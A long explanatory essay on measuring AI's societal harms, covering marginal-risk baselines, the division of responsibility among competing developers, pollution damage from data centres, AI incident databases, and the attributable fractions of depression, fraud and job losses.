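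A tax may be the wrong response to some harms. Suppose a bank's AI system wrongly refuses loans to members of an ethnic minority, and the government charges the bank $500 for each refusal. The bank could then keep discriminating whenever a refusal was worth more than $500 to it. Faivre and Cen object that pricing a violation of rights suggests that a certain amount of it is acceptable. They also argue that for some harms the victim's loss is so much greater than any feasible payment that a tax would trivialise it. Both are good reasons not to sell permission to discriminate. They are weaker reasons to omit the wrongful refusals from an account, which can report their number beside the dollar total and leave the remedy to the courts.

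### Compared with what?

The harm attributed to a release also depends on the baseline. Suppose fraudsters would steal $100 million a year without AI, $140 million with last year's models, $148 million with rivals' current models, and $150 million once a new model is also released. The new model's harm is $50 million a year compared with a world without AI, $10 million compared with last year's models, and $2 million compared with rivals' current models.

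All three baselines have a use, but developers often don't say which one they mean. AI researchers use "marginal risk" for the difference between the risk with a model and the risk at some baseline. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the baseline is a world without language models, so the "marginal" figure measures the risk added by the whole technology, not by one more release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) instead compares a model with existing tools, including rivals' models. If the new model only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get, the framework treats its added risk as minimal, though it notes that most evaluations do not make this comparison systematically.

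Existing models are the realistic baseline for a single decision, since nobody can return to 2022. But risk can compound when every developer uses this baseline repeatedly. If each release adds a tenth to the risk left by the one before, and a new model appears every three months, the risk after five years is almost seven times what it was, though no single step looks alarming. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of such exponential growth, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that it may go undetected when baselines keep shifting.

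A second figure, measured from a fixed date, would show the growth. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* suggests 2023-level technology as one such baseline and asks developers to state which kind they are using. The fixed figure shows how much the industry has advanced since that date, but not what one release will change.

### Harm that belongs to nobody

Suppose ten companies offer similar models that together cause 100 units of harm. If any one company withdrew its model, most of its users would switch to another, and the harm would fall by only 2 units. Across all ten companies, these reductions add up to 20 units. The other 80 are real, but no company could prevent them by withdrawing alone.

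The gap can be even wider with fewer companies. A comment on *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a hypothetical example of three developers who each have an 80 per cent chance of building an AI that could kill everyone. Whoever builds it first has a 90 per cent chance of failing to make it safe. The total risk is about 89 per cent. With two developers it would still be about 86 per cent, so each developer's marginal contribution is less than 3 percentage points.

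This happens because one developer's failure makes the others' redundant. The problem almost disappears when risks are small and independent. If ten developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is 9.6 per cent and the marginal figures add up to 9.1 per cent. Marginal figures can also add up to more than the total harm. If a criminal needs two models together to carry out an attack, removing either one prevents it, so each developer is assigned all the harm.

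A developer who claims that its model is replaceable has to show that users would switch to a rival. For deliberate misuse, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) sets out three conditions: criminals must know that the rival model can help them, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. The paper treats the first two conditions as questionable and the third as unlikely to hold. For accidents, such as bad health advice, it predicts that harm will grow with the number of people exposed. A new chatbot that attracts people who would not otherwise have used one would therefore add to the harm, even if rivals offer similar chatbots.

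Coal companies benefited from a similar argument. The US Bureau of Land Management approved four coal leases in Wyoming after concluding that they would not raise national carbon dioxide emissions, because companies would otherwise mine the same amount of coal elsewhere. In an opinion by Judge Briscoe (2017), a federal appeals court reversed the decision that had upheld the leases. The court said the theory "contradicted basic economic principles", according to E&E News' *Feds on notice as court smacks down climate review for coal*. When there is less coal for sale, its price rises and power companies burn less of it. Similarly, one more AI model puts pressure on rivals to cut their prices, and people use more AI in total. Other suppliers rarely replace everything that one company withholds, though they may replace nearly all of it.

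### Who should answer for the remainder

One reply is to divide the whole harm among the ten companies, either equally, at 10 units each, or according to how many people use each company's model. Courts sometimes do something like this. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some courts would hold all five liable.

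Climate researchers have tried to divide responsibility for warming among countries, which is difficult because the effect of one country's emissions depends on everyone else's. Trudinger and Enting (2005), in *Comparison of formalisms for attributing responsibility for climate change*, found that different methods typically gave results within a few per cent of each other. The choice of method mattered about a fifth as much as other choices, such as which climate model to use. It would matter far more for the ten AI companies, because a company's share is five times its marginal harm. *Calculating historical contributions to climate change* calls the treatment of this interdependence a political choice, which is even more true for the AI companies.

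Charging companies their shares of the harm can also backfire if only one has to pay. Suppose each model brings its company and users benefits worth 5 units. If only one company has to pay its share of 10, it withdraws, and society loses 5 units of benefit to avoid 2 units of harm. If all ten have to pay their shares, all withdraw, and society gives up 50 units of benefit to avoid 100 units of harm. If each company is instead charged only for its marginal harm of 2, all ten stay, and society is 50 units worse off than without them.

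That example supports a different reply, which is to account for the industry as a whole. The account should cover whatever the decision-maker can change, so a government that can regulate all ten companies should use the figure of 100. A company that controls only its own model can prevent 2. A government that can regulate only seven of the companies needs an estimate of what would happen if those seven withdrew, which neither figure provides.

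Companies could object that this counts only 2 units against each of them when it acts alone. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies allow for the risk from rivals' expected models, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The safety policies of at least six companies already refer to rivals' models in some way. The figure of 2 is still the right measure of what one withdrawal would achieve, but it is a poor guide to what the companies should agree to do together. A company that reports only the 2 makes such an agreement look less valuable than it is.

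The last reply is to count only how much sooner a release brings about harm. If a model leads to $10 million of fraud a month, and a rival would otherwise have released an equivalent six months later, the first developer is responsible for $60 million, not for all the fraud in later years. The figure can be higher if banks would have used those six months to improve their defences, or lower if the first release gives them an early warning.

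This works well for a developer who is clearly ahead, but it assigns nothing to the companies that follow. It also depends on knowing when the rival would have released its model if the first developer had waited. Suppose the rival had planned to take a year, but hurried after the first release and finished in six months. The releases are six months apart, but the first developer brought the harm forward by twelve months, so its bill should be $120 million.

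## Tracing a harm from source to victim: the data centre case

After choosing a unit and a baseline, an analyst traces the harm from its source to the people it hurts. Among AI's harms, this is easiest for pollution from the power plants that supply data centres. *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) does this for about 2,800 American data centres and estimates the damage in 2025 at $24.6 billion.

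### From electricity to deaths

The impact pathway splits the problem into steps that different specialists have already studied. Suppose a data centre in Virginia needs more power, and a coal plant in West Virginia burns more coal to supply it. The plant's sulphur dioxide drifts east and turns into fine particles small enough to travel deep into the lungs. People in Maryland breathe them in, and a few die earlier than they otherwise would have.

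Muller began with a commercial list of data centres that gives the power each one's computers draw. To get from power to electricity used in a year, he multiplied:

MWh = (kW ÷ 1,000) × PUE × 8,760 × LF

Here kW is the power of the computers, and PUE (power usage effectiveness) scales it up to include cooling and other overheads. The figure 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and LF (load factor) is the average share of its capacity that a centre uses, which he set at 55 per cent. A centre with 40,000 kW of computers and a PUE of 1.3 would use about 250,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year.

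The centre's emissions, E, of each pollutant depend on the power plants in its part of the grid:

E = MWh × (emissions from all the region's plants ÷ MWh from all the region's plants)

If those plants emit 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh on average, the centre's share is 100,000 tonnes a year.

For the other pollutants, he used AP4, a computer model of how emissions spread and react in the air. It gives the rise in fine particles in each county, and a third formula converts that rise into deaths in each age group:

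Deaths = P × m × (1 − exp(−β × ΔC))

P is the number of people, m is the share of them who die in a normal year, and ΔC is the rise in fine particles. β measures how strongly particles raise the risk of death, as estimated from studies that follow large groups of people for many years. Suppose the 40,000 kW centre adds 0.001 micrograms of particles to each cubic metre of air breathed by 8 million people, of whom 1 per cent die each year. If β is 0.006, the formula gives about half an extra death a year.

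Muller valued each death at about $10 million. This figure, called the value of a statistical life, is what people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. Half a death therefore comes to about $5 million. He left out illness because deaths account for most of the damage, and because someone hospitalised with asthma who later dies of it could be counted twice.

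### The price of a tonne of carbon dioxide

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever the power plant stands, but the damage falls on the whole world and continues for centuries. Economists therefore estimate it once, as the social cost of carbon, and apply the result to every tonne. They model the world economy and climate twice, the second time with slightly higher emissions. The extra gas raises temperatures, and the higher temperatures do extra damage, for example to harvests, health and coastal property. The last step converts each future year's extra damage to its present value and adds up the years:

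Social cost of carbon = sum over future years t of (damage with the extra tonne − damage without it) ÷ (1 + r)^t

The discount rate, r, is one of several uncertain inputs. Modellers must also forecast population, economic growth and technology over a very long period, because these determine how many people a hotter climate will affect and how well they can protect themselves.

By default, Muller values the damage at $190 a tonne, a federal estimate from 2023. He also tried an earlier federal estimate of about $50. At $190, the centre's 100,000 tonnes cause $19 million of damage, about four times as much as its fine particles cause.

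### What the total depends on

Data centres used 251 terawatt-hours in 2025, between 5 and 6 per cent of American electricity. Greenhouse gases accounted for about 80 per cent of the $24.6 billion in damage. The total damage averaged about 9.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, while American businesses paid about 13 cents for the electricity itself.

Muller then changed one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Climate damage ($ billion) | Air pollution damage ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) | Total per MWh |
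|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 20.0 | 4.6 | 24.6 | $98 |
| Carbon dioxide at $50 a tonne | 5.3 | 4.6 | 9.9 | $39 |
| Data centres run at 75 per cent of capacity | 27.3 | 6.3 | 33.6 | $98 |
| Stronger effect of particles on deaths | 20.0 | 10.7 | 30.7 | $122 |

His stated range is $10 billion to $33 billion, but the last two assumptions could both be right, which would bring the total to about $42 billion. The price of carbon makes the largest difference. The dispute over that price is about climate economics, so better data on AI would not help settle it.

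The damage per MWh also varies by location. Among the ten states whose data centres do the most damage, it ranges from $66 in Oregon to $152 in Iowa, and in six of the ten it exceeds the price businesses pay for power. Nationally, the total damage equals about 5 per cent of the data-processing industry's output. In North Dakota, it is more than five times the industry's output in the state, although most of that damage falls on people elsewhere. Planned data centres would add about $21 billion in damage a year.

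### A second estimate

Han, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Health-Informed Computing*, estimated that American data centres caused $6.7 billion in public health costs in 2023, including the cost of 433 early deaths. They projected $11.7 billion to $20.9 billion for 2028. Their 2023 figure is much lower than Muller's total because they did not count climate damage. Their estimate for air pollution alone is higher than his, at $38 per MWh compared with $18.

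About $3 of the difference comes from the diesel generators that data centres keep for power cuts, which only Han and colleagues included. They also counted ozone and illnesses such as asthma, so their estimate comes to about $15 million for each death, compared with his $10 million. Their estimate of deaths per MWh is roughly a quarter higher as well, possibly because their emissions data are based on the pollution rules of May 2018, whereas his main emissions data are from 2025.

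The choice of health study can matter more than all of this. Using the study that finds a stronger particle effect raises Muller's estimate of air pollution damage to $43 per MWh, more than Han and colleagues found.

Their paper also shows how such estimates can be used to compare training sites. They calculated that training a model about the size of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, would do $0.23 million of damage to health if done in Prineville, Oregon, and $2.5 million if done in Altoona, Iowa. The electricity would cost slightly over $2 million in either place, so a developer looking only at its power bill would have no reason to prefer Oregon.

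They then simulated moving work among one technology company's data centres. Choosing the sites with the lowest carbon emissions cut those emissions by 7 per cent but raised health costs by 3 per cent, because some low-carbon electricity comes from plants upwind of large populations. Choosing sites by the combined cost of electricity, health damage and carbon, priced at $50 a ton, cut health costs by 25 per cent and slightly reduced both carbon emissions and the electricity bill.

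### Which power plants?

Both estimates assume that a data centre's electricity comes from the average mix of power plants in its region. That is a reasonable way to divide up existing pollution, but it can badly misjudge the effect of adding a data centre. Suppose a region gets half its power from gas and half from nuclear reactors already running at full capacity. Gas plants would have to supply all the extra power for a new data centre, so its emissions per unit of electricity would be twice the regional average.

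For this reason, *Retail electricity costs and emissions incentives are misaligned* (2025) recommends marginal emission rates, the rates of the plants that respond to a change in demand, for deciding where to put new loads. These rates cover only the short run, and *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) points out that sustained growth in demand also affects which plants companies build and when they close old ones. A data centre does much more damage than an estimate from average emission rates would show if it keeps a coal plant open for five more years, and may do much less if it pays for a new wind farm.

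Analysts who use a grid's average carbon intensity can still reach different figures for it. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, studied 403 of the largest centres. They attributed 37 to 54 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to them over a year and found that their electricity was about 48 per cent more carbon-intensive than the national average. For Virginia they used 535 grams per kilowatt-hour, while Muller's figures imply about 390. They divided the grid into different regions than Muller did, and used data from 2023 rather than 2025. At $190 a tonne, the difference comes to about $28 per MWh.

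### Data centres that make their own power

Regional averages do not work for a data centre with its own power plant. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* examines the largest known example, a fleet of turbines in Mississippi that supplies SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. By July 2026 the fleet had a capacity of about 1.8 gigawatts, more than the largest American nuclear reactor. Its hourly emissions are not public, and the nearest recently active official monitor for nitrogen dioxide is 25 kilometres away. The researchers compared satellite readings from 2026 with those from the same days in 2024 and 2025. Nitrogen dioxide near the turbines had risen by about half, the most unusual increase at any of 656 American urban locations since 2020.

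The satellites confirmed the source of the pollution, but the researchers estimated the deaths with an impact pathway, starting from each turbine's type and running time. They estimated that fine particles formed from nitrogen oxides cause 4.4 deaths a year, valued at $49 million. The particles take hours to form, so half of the deaths occur more than about 150 kilometres away, well beyond the plume that the satellites can detect. About 82 per cent occur outside Mississippi, the state that allowed the turbines.

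The researchers checked this result against the AP4 model, which gave 6.0 deaths, compared with 5.4 from their own air model under the same assumptions. Switching to a more recent health study nearly doubled their main estimate, to 8.5 deaths. None of these figures includes ozone, childhood asthma from nitrogen dioxide, the particles the turbines emit directly, or climate damage.

Nearly all the deaths come from turbines without selective catalytic reduction, a device that removes most nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. Installed on a new turbine for 30 years, the device would prevent damage worth about one and a half times its cost. But Mississippi classed the turbines as temporary, with a planned stay of less than a year, and the device costs more than the damage it would prevent in that time. The same is true if an analyst counts only damage inside Mississippi. The owner can move a turbine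 to another site and run it for decades, so its service life is the better period for comparing cost and damage.

Backup generators are a smaller source, but diesel generators emit 200 to 600 times as much nitrogen oxide per unit of electricity as gas-fired power plants, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Advance AI with Cleaner Air and Healthier Outcomes*. Han and colleagues assumed that the generators emit a tenth of what their permits allow. A state review had found that they emitted about 7 per cent of the permitted amount in 2023. At a tenth, emissions from Virginia's generators would cost $220 million to $300 million a year. If long power cuts pushed emissions up to the legal limit, the cost would be ten times as high.

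### How much of this is AI?

Data centres mostly do work other than AI, such as storing photographs, streaming films and running company websites. Cryptocurrency mining alone causes about a fifth of the damage. Muller borrowed an estimate that AI accounts for roughly 15 per cent of data centres' energy use, which puts AI's share of the damage at $3.7 billion. He called the calculation provisional, and AI's share is probably rising fast. Better metering would not fully solve the problem, because it is unclear which uses count as AI. Faivre and Cen ask whether electricity for a search engine counts if developers later use the search results to train a model.

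He then compared the $3.7 billion in damage with what AI might add to the economy. The damage is 2.4 per cent of the gain if AI raises American GDP by 0.5 per cent, and about 12 per cent if AI raises it by only 0.1 per cent. The conclusion that pollution is small beside the possible benefits holds even if the estimate of AI's share is much too low. If AI were responsible for all $24.6 billion, the damage would be about 16 per cent of the gain from a 0.5 per cent rise in GDP.

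The comparison, however, sets a single kind of harm against all of AI's output, leaving out fraud, lost skills and accidents. It also compares assumed gains with damage estimated for 2025, although an AI industry large enough to raise GDP by several per cent would use far more electricity. GDP includes the output that goes into replacing worn-out chips, which leaves nobody better off.

### Water and household bills

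Neither national estimate includes water or higher electricity bills. Faivre and Cen cite accounts from towns near data centres where changes in water pressure have interrupted the supply. Utilities meter the water, so an analyst could trace this harm in a similar way, from the litres a data centre uses, to the hours residents go without water, to what they would pay to avoid the interruption.

Higher electricity bills are harder to account for. In Ohio, the utility AEP told residential customers to expect an increase of $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. The Nation's Health reported research suggesting that this demand could raise power costs by as much as 57 per cent in some regions by 2030. Part of any such increase is a transfer, so adding all of it to Muller's total would overstate the damage.

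Part of the cost comes from uncertainty. When a data centre uses less power than it reserved, regulators may let the utility recover the cost of the idle equipment from its other customers. Ohio now requires large data centres to pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Critics say the rule has flaws, but to the extent that it works, it turns an external cost into one that the data centre pays.

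### How federal agencies stopped pricing the damage

The prices Muller used came from the American government, which has since abandoned most of them. In early 2025 President Trump disbanded the group of agencies that maintained a common social cost of carbon. On 5 May Trump's acting regulatory chief, Clark (2025), told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* that they would need to put a money value on greenhouse gases in "few to none" of their decisions. He said that where courts require an agency to count emissions, it should report the quantity and not the dollar damage. Chemnick (2025) reported in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* that the guidance revoked the $190 figure.

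Clark's reason was that the uncertainties are too great. His list covers most of the chain, including the economic effects of warming, future growth and population, new technology and the discount rate. These uncertainties are real and help explain why one federal estimate was almost four times another. But he also listed whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, a question climate scientists settled long ago. Michael Greenstone, an economist at the University of Chicago, told Friedman of the New York Times that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy.

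The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) followed the guidance in June 2025, when it proposed to repeal carbon limits for power plants without pricing the climate damage (Chemnick, 2025, *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*). The first Trump administration had still priced the damage, though at a much lower figure, according to E&E News in *Inside EPA's analysis for killing the endangerment finding*.

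In January 2026 the EPA also stopped putting a dollar value on the health damage from fine particles and ozone, starting with a rule on combustion turbines (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations*, 2026). The agency argued that its earlier figures had given the public a false sense of precision. A spokesperson told Axios that the agency still considers health even when it does not put a price on it (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026).

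*How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, by economists at Resources for the Future, replied that the agency had published ranges for decades and that expert panels had repeatedly endorsed its methods. Those panels concluded that fine particles cause early deaths and found no level below which the risk disappears. The agency also kept pricing the costs to industry, which are uncertain too, and its analysis of the turbine rule spends six lines on that uncertainty.

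The agency is right that the death estimates are imprecise, since using a different health study can double them. But all the studies in use give a number well above zero, and a harm with no dollar value is easily left out of a comparison made in dollars. In February 2026 Trump revoked the "endangerment finding", the 2009 decision that had required the government to regulate greenhouse gases (Tandon, Keating and colleagues, 2026, *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?*). That September the agency repealed most of the carbon standards for power plants, and EPA (2026) put the savings at up to $310 billion. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates, without relying on any price for carbon, that the lost health benefits alone are worth more than twice the savings.

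An account of data centres that followed federal practice in late 2026 would leave out all of the $24.6 billion. Some states may take a different approach. Virginia, whose data centres use more electricity than any other state's, included language on the social cost of carbon in its new energy plan (Pope, 2026, *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?*).

### Why the method works here

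Pollution from data centres is a diffuse and delayed harm, yet the two national estimates of its health cost per MWh differ by only a factor of two. This is possible for three reasons. First, utilities meter the centres' electricity use. Companies often keep it private, but an outsider can make a fair guess from the size of the building's power supply. Second, the chemistry is known, so a modeller can predict how much particle pollution a tonne of sulphur dioxide will form and where it will go. Third, epidemiologists have studied the health effects for decades. One of the studies behind Muller's figures followed people in six American cities from 1974 to 2009.

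Most other harms from AI lack all three. To adapt his formula for deaths to skill loss, an analyst would let P be the number of users, m the share of them who make a serious mistake in a normal year, and ΔC the amount of work they hand over to a chatbot. Developers can count tokens, but a token used to check an essay is a different exposure from one used to write it. No established theory predicts how much skill a person loses per hour of use, and nobody has followed users for 35 years. The analyst would have to guess β, which could be negative for people who learn from the chatbot.

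## Measuring diffuse harms after deployment

Muller could work forwards from electricity to deaths. Nobody has measured the intermediate steps for lost skills, lost jobs and mental health, so the alternative is to start with all the depression or unemployment in a population and estimate how much of it would not exist without AI.

### Counting incidents

The simplest approach is to collect the cases that people notice. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project launched in 2020, gathers news reports of harm involving AI and combines reports of the same event into one entry. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that by October 2025 the year's incidents had passed the total for 2024.

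*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) used the database to study how harm comes about. In some incidents, people build AI to do harm, misuse an ordinary system, or attack one. In others, the system makes an error, its human supervisor fails to step in, or it works as intended but does damage because it doesn't suit its setting. AI errors were the most common mechanism in a random sample of 200 incidents, contributing to 89.

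Incidents collected from news reports are useful for preventing harm but not for measuring it. Journalists prefer striking stories, so the mix of incidents reflects what makes news. Hoffmann also required a direct link between what the AI did and the damage. That excluded the effects of AI's energy use, students' overreliance on AI and the effects of AI companions on relationships, all of which rarely appear as separate events.

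Entries also differ enormously in the size of the harm. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries that the database added between May and July 2026. A $13,000 scam that imitated the voice of a man's daughter counts as one entry, and so does a platform used by scam networks with $75 million in proceeds. Only five of the 148 are about jobs, prices or the profiling of individuals, though these could easily be among the largest harms in monetary terms.

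The 148 entries were 37 per cent more than the 108 that Atherton's earlier *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reported for November to January, but harm may not have grown. Atherton, who edits the database, noticed AI-generated videos about Kosovo's election and searched back through the local press for more. As a result, 14 of the 25 new entries on political influence came from Kosovo, which has under two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

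Incident counts also depend on how an incident is defined. The OECD's AI incident monitor also covers hazards, which are events that could have led to harm but did not. It lists about 18,900 entries, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database.

Weighting incidents by severity would help if people agreed on severity. In a pilot study for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated the harm in ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Ten incidents are too few to estimate agreement precisely, but two people who disagree this much about severity would probably also disagree about the dollar value of the harm.

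The number of recorded software flaws can be a poor measure of the damage they do. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded flaws in 2026 by 13 November, while another tracker had counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. But a flaw does no damage until an attacker uses it, and attackers were using only about 1.4 per cent of the flaws.

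Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found that the number of recorded security flaws rose by 45 per cent from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the number newly known to have been exploited rose by 10 per cent. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help, about the same share as for flaws in general. A higher count of recorded flaws can mean less damage if defenders find the flaws first and repair them.

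The share of flaws exploited held steady at 1.4 per cent while the total doubled, so the number of exploited flaws doubled too. The share had fallen beforehand, from 1.9 per cent in the first half of 2025, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). Google's researchers, who keep their own count, found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, as Greig (2026) reports in *Google*. Attackers can take months or years to use a flaw, so the count of 14 will probably grow. Even a complete list of exploited flaws would not show how many organisations each attack hit, or what it cost them.

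### The attributable fraction

Tobacco researchers compared how often smokers and non-smokers fell ill and used Levin's formula to work out how many cases smoking had caused, so they did not have to rely on reported cases.

Let p be the share of the population that is exposed, and let RR, the relative risk, be how many times likelier exposed people are to fall ill. If the risk for unexposed people is r, the average risk across the population is r × (1 + p(RR − 1)). Without the exposure it would be r. The share of cases that the exposure caused is therefore:

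Attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) ÷ (1 + p(RR − 1))

Suppose 40 per cent of a population uses chatbots, users are 10 per cent more likely than non-users to develop some illness, and there are 100,000 cases a year. The attributable fraction is 0.04 ÷ 1.04, so chatbots cause about 3,850 of the cases. If users are only 2 per cent more likely to fall ill, chatbots cause about 790.

Telling these two possibilities apart takes a very large study. If 10 per cent of non-users have the illness, researchers need about 15,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a relative risk of 1.10. For a relative risk of 1.02 they need about 360,000.

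A larger sample does not correct for hidden differences between users and non-users. In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues considered the suggestion that some inborn trait made people both smoke and get lung cancer. They pointed out that if smokers have nine times the risk, a trait that fully explains the difference must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody could find such a trait. With a relative risk of 1.10, the trait need only be 10 per cent more common among users, which could easily be true of loneliness or poor sleep.

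### Chatbots and depression

Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed 20,847 adults in spring 2025, of whom 10.3 per cent used AI at least once a day. On a standard questionnaire, 32.0 per cent of daily users had at least moderate depression, compared with 25.9 per cent of everyone else. That is a relative risk of 1.24, which falls to about 1.20 after adjusting for age, income and similar differences. The formula then gives a rough estimate that 2 per cent of cases are attributable to daily AI use, or about 1.4 million American adults if the survey is representative of the country.

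An odds ratio is easily mistaken for a relative risk in this calculation. Perlis and colleagues report the adjusted difference as an odds ratio of 1.29. Odds compare the number of people who are depressed with the number who are not, and for a common condition an odds ratio exaggerates the difference in risk. *The Hidden Costs of AI for American Households* (Bharwani, Jones and colleagues, 2026) says that daily users are 30 per cent more likely to be depressed. Using 1.3 as the relative risk in the formula would add about 700,000 people to the total.

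The much bigger problem is that the 1.4 million assumes AI causes the depression. Perlis and colleagues say that their results are equally consistent with depressed people turning to AI, or with neither causing the other. There is some evidence that distress comes first:

- In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, 35.3 per cent of the American adults surveyed used AI to discuss or manage mental-health concerns at least one day in a typical week, and people with symptoms were more likely to.
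- A study of Chinese adolescents, described in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, followed the same people over time. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health.
- People who used AI several times a day were no more depressed than those who used it once a day. Compared with people who never used it, they scored 0.86 points higher on the 27-point questionnaire, and once-a-day users scored 1.08 points higher. If AI caused the depression, heavier use would normally do more harm.

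Why people use AI seems to matter more than how much they use it. Perlis and colleagues found a link between depression and personal use, but not use for work or school. Among the Chinese students in *Beyond Frequency*, how often they used AI was unrelated to depressive symptoms, but those who used it for company had slightly more symptoms and those who used it to look things up had fewer. This pattern could arise because AI use affects depression or because depression affects how people use AI. If AI accounts for half of the extra risk among daily users, the estimate of 1.4 million falls to about 700,000. If AI helps more people than it harms, the estimate is negative.

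OpenAI has data that no survey can match. In October 2025 it estimated that, in a given week, 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that came to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. These figures show how many people in distress a better answer might help, but not how many ChatGPT harmed, because many of its users would be suicidal in any given week even without it. To estimate that harm, OpenAI would have to compare users with similar people who did not use ChatGPT.

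An experiment can settle the direction of causation if it randomly assigns the suspected cause. In 2025, OpenAI and MIT ran a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day. Those who used it most were lonelier at the end. But the researchers randomly assigned only the type of conversation and whether people typed or spoke, while participants chose how long to use it. The trial therefore does not establish whether heavy use made people lonely.

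### How much fraud is due to AI?

The formula also works for fraud, with scam attempts in place of people. Bharwani and colleagues list $148 billion in American losses among the hidden costs of AI, but that figure covers all online scams and cybercrime in 2025. If AI helps with 30 per cent of scam attempts and makes those attempts 50 per cent more lucrative, it is responsible for 13 per cent of the losses, or $19 billion. If it makes them only 10 per cent more lucrative, the figure is about $4 billion.

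Even when a scammer uses AI, only part of the loss is due to it. In the first of these cases, a third of the money lost to AI-assisted scams would not have been lost without AI. The FBI recorded $893 million in AI-related losses, so about $300 million of that would be due to AI.

Both percentages in this example are invented, and real ones are hard to get because victims rarely learn what tools the scammer used. The AI developer is also unknown in more than a third of the database's incidents since 2023, according to Booth. The calculation also assumes a fixed number of attempts, but a scammer who can clone voices cheaply may make many more calls.

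### Comparing places and groups

Hidden differences between people matter less when their access to a technology doesn't depend on their own choices. Facebook, for example, opened to Harvard students in February 2004 and to other American colleges in stages over the next two years or so. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin matched the opening dates to a long-running survey of students' health.

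Suppose depression rises from 20 to 25 per cent at a college that has just got Facebook, and from 20 to 22 per cent at one that doesn't have it yet. Whatever raised depression at the second college presumably affected the first as well, so the estimated effect of Facebook is the remaining 3 percentage points. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It assumes that depression rates at the two colleges would have changed by the same amount without Facebook.

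Braghieri et al. found that Facebook's arrival at colleges worsened students' mental health by about a fifth as much as losing a job does. They compared whole colleges, so their estimate includes any harm to students who never joined. Comparing users with non-users would have missed that harm, and could have made Facebook look harmless if it hurt both groups equally.

The same approach works for AI systems that are introduced gradually. Hoffmann describes a 2024 evaluation of ShotSpotter, a gunfire detection system that Chicago's police began to roll out in 2016. The system sent officers to about 70 alerts a day, and they took longer to reach people who had called 911. None of those callers could have known that a gunshot detector had delayed the police.

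ChatGPT became available to most of the world on the same day, which left researchers few places without it to use for comparison. Italy blocked it for about four weeks in spring 2023, but that is too short to reveal a slow harm. Most researchers have instead compared people whose work is more or less exposed to AI, which is a weaker method because those people also differ in other ways.

### Jobs

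In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen applied this method to records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. From late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, fell by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the exposed occupations held steady or grew. The pattern remained in comparisons of workers within the same firm, so a bad year for particular companies cannot explain it. It could still reflect a change that affected junior office workers everywhere, such as the end of the hiring boom that followed the pandemic.

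By contrast, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) found essentially no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours through 2024, using surveys of 25,000 Danish workers linked to official records. Both studies may be right, because the Danish one surveyed people who had jobs and could easily miss graduates whom nobody hired.

A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs*, also examines missing hires. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. Since April 2023, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to people never being hired and names AI as a possible cause.

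The 1.5 million figure is the gap between white-collar employment and its trend line, so it reflects everything that has pushed employment off that trend since 2020, including higher interest rates. Attributing the full figure to AI assumes an attributable fraction of 100 per cent. If the true fraction is a tenth, AI accounts for 150,000 of those jobs.

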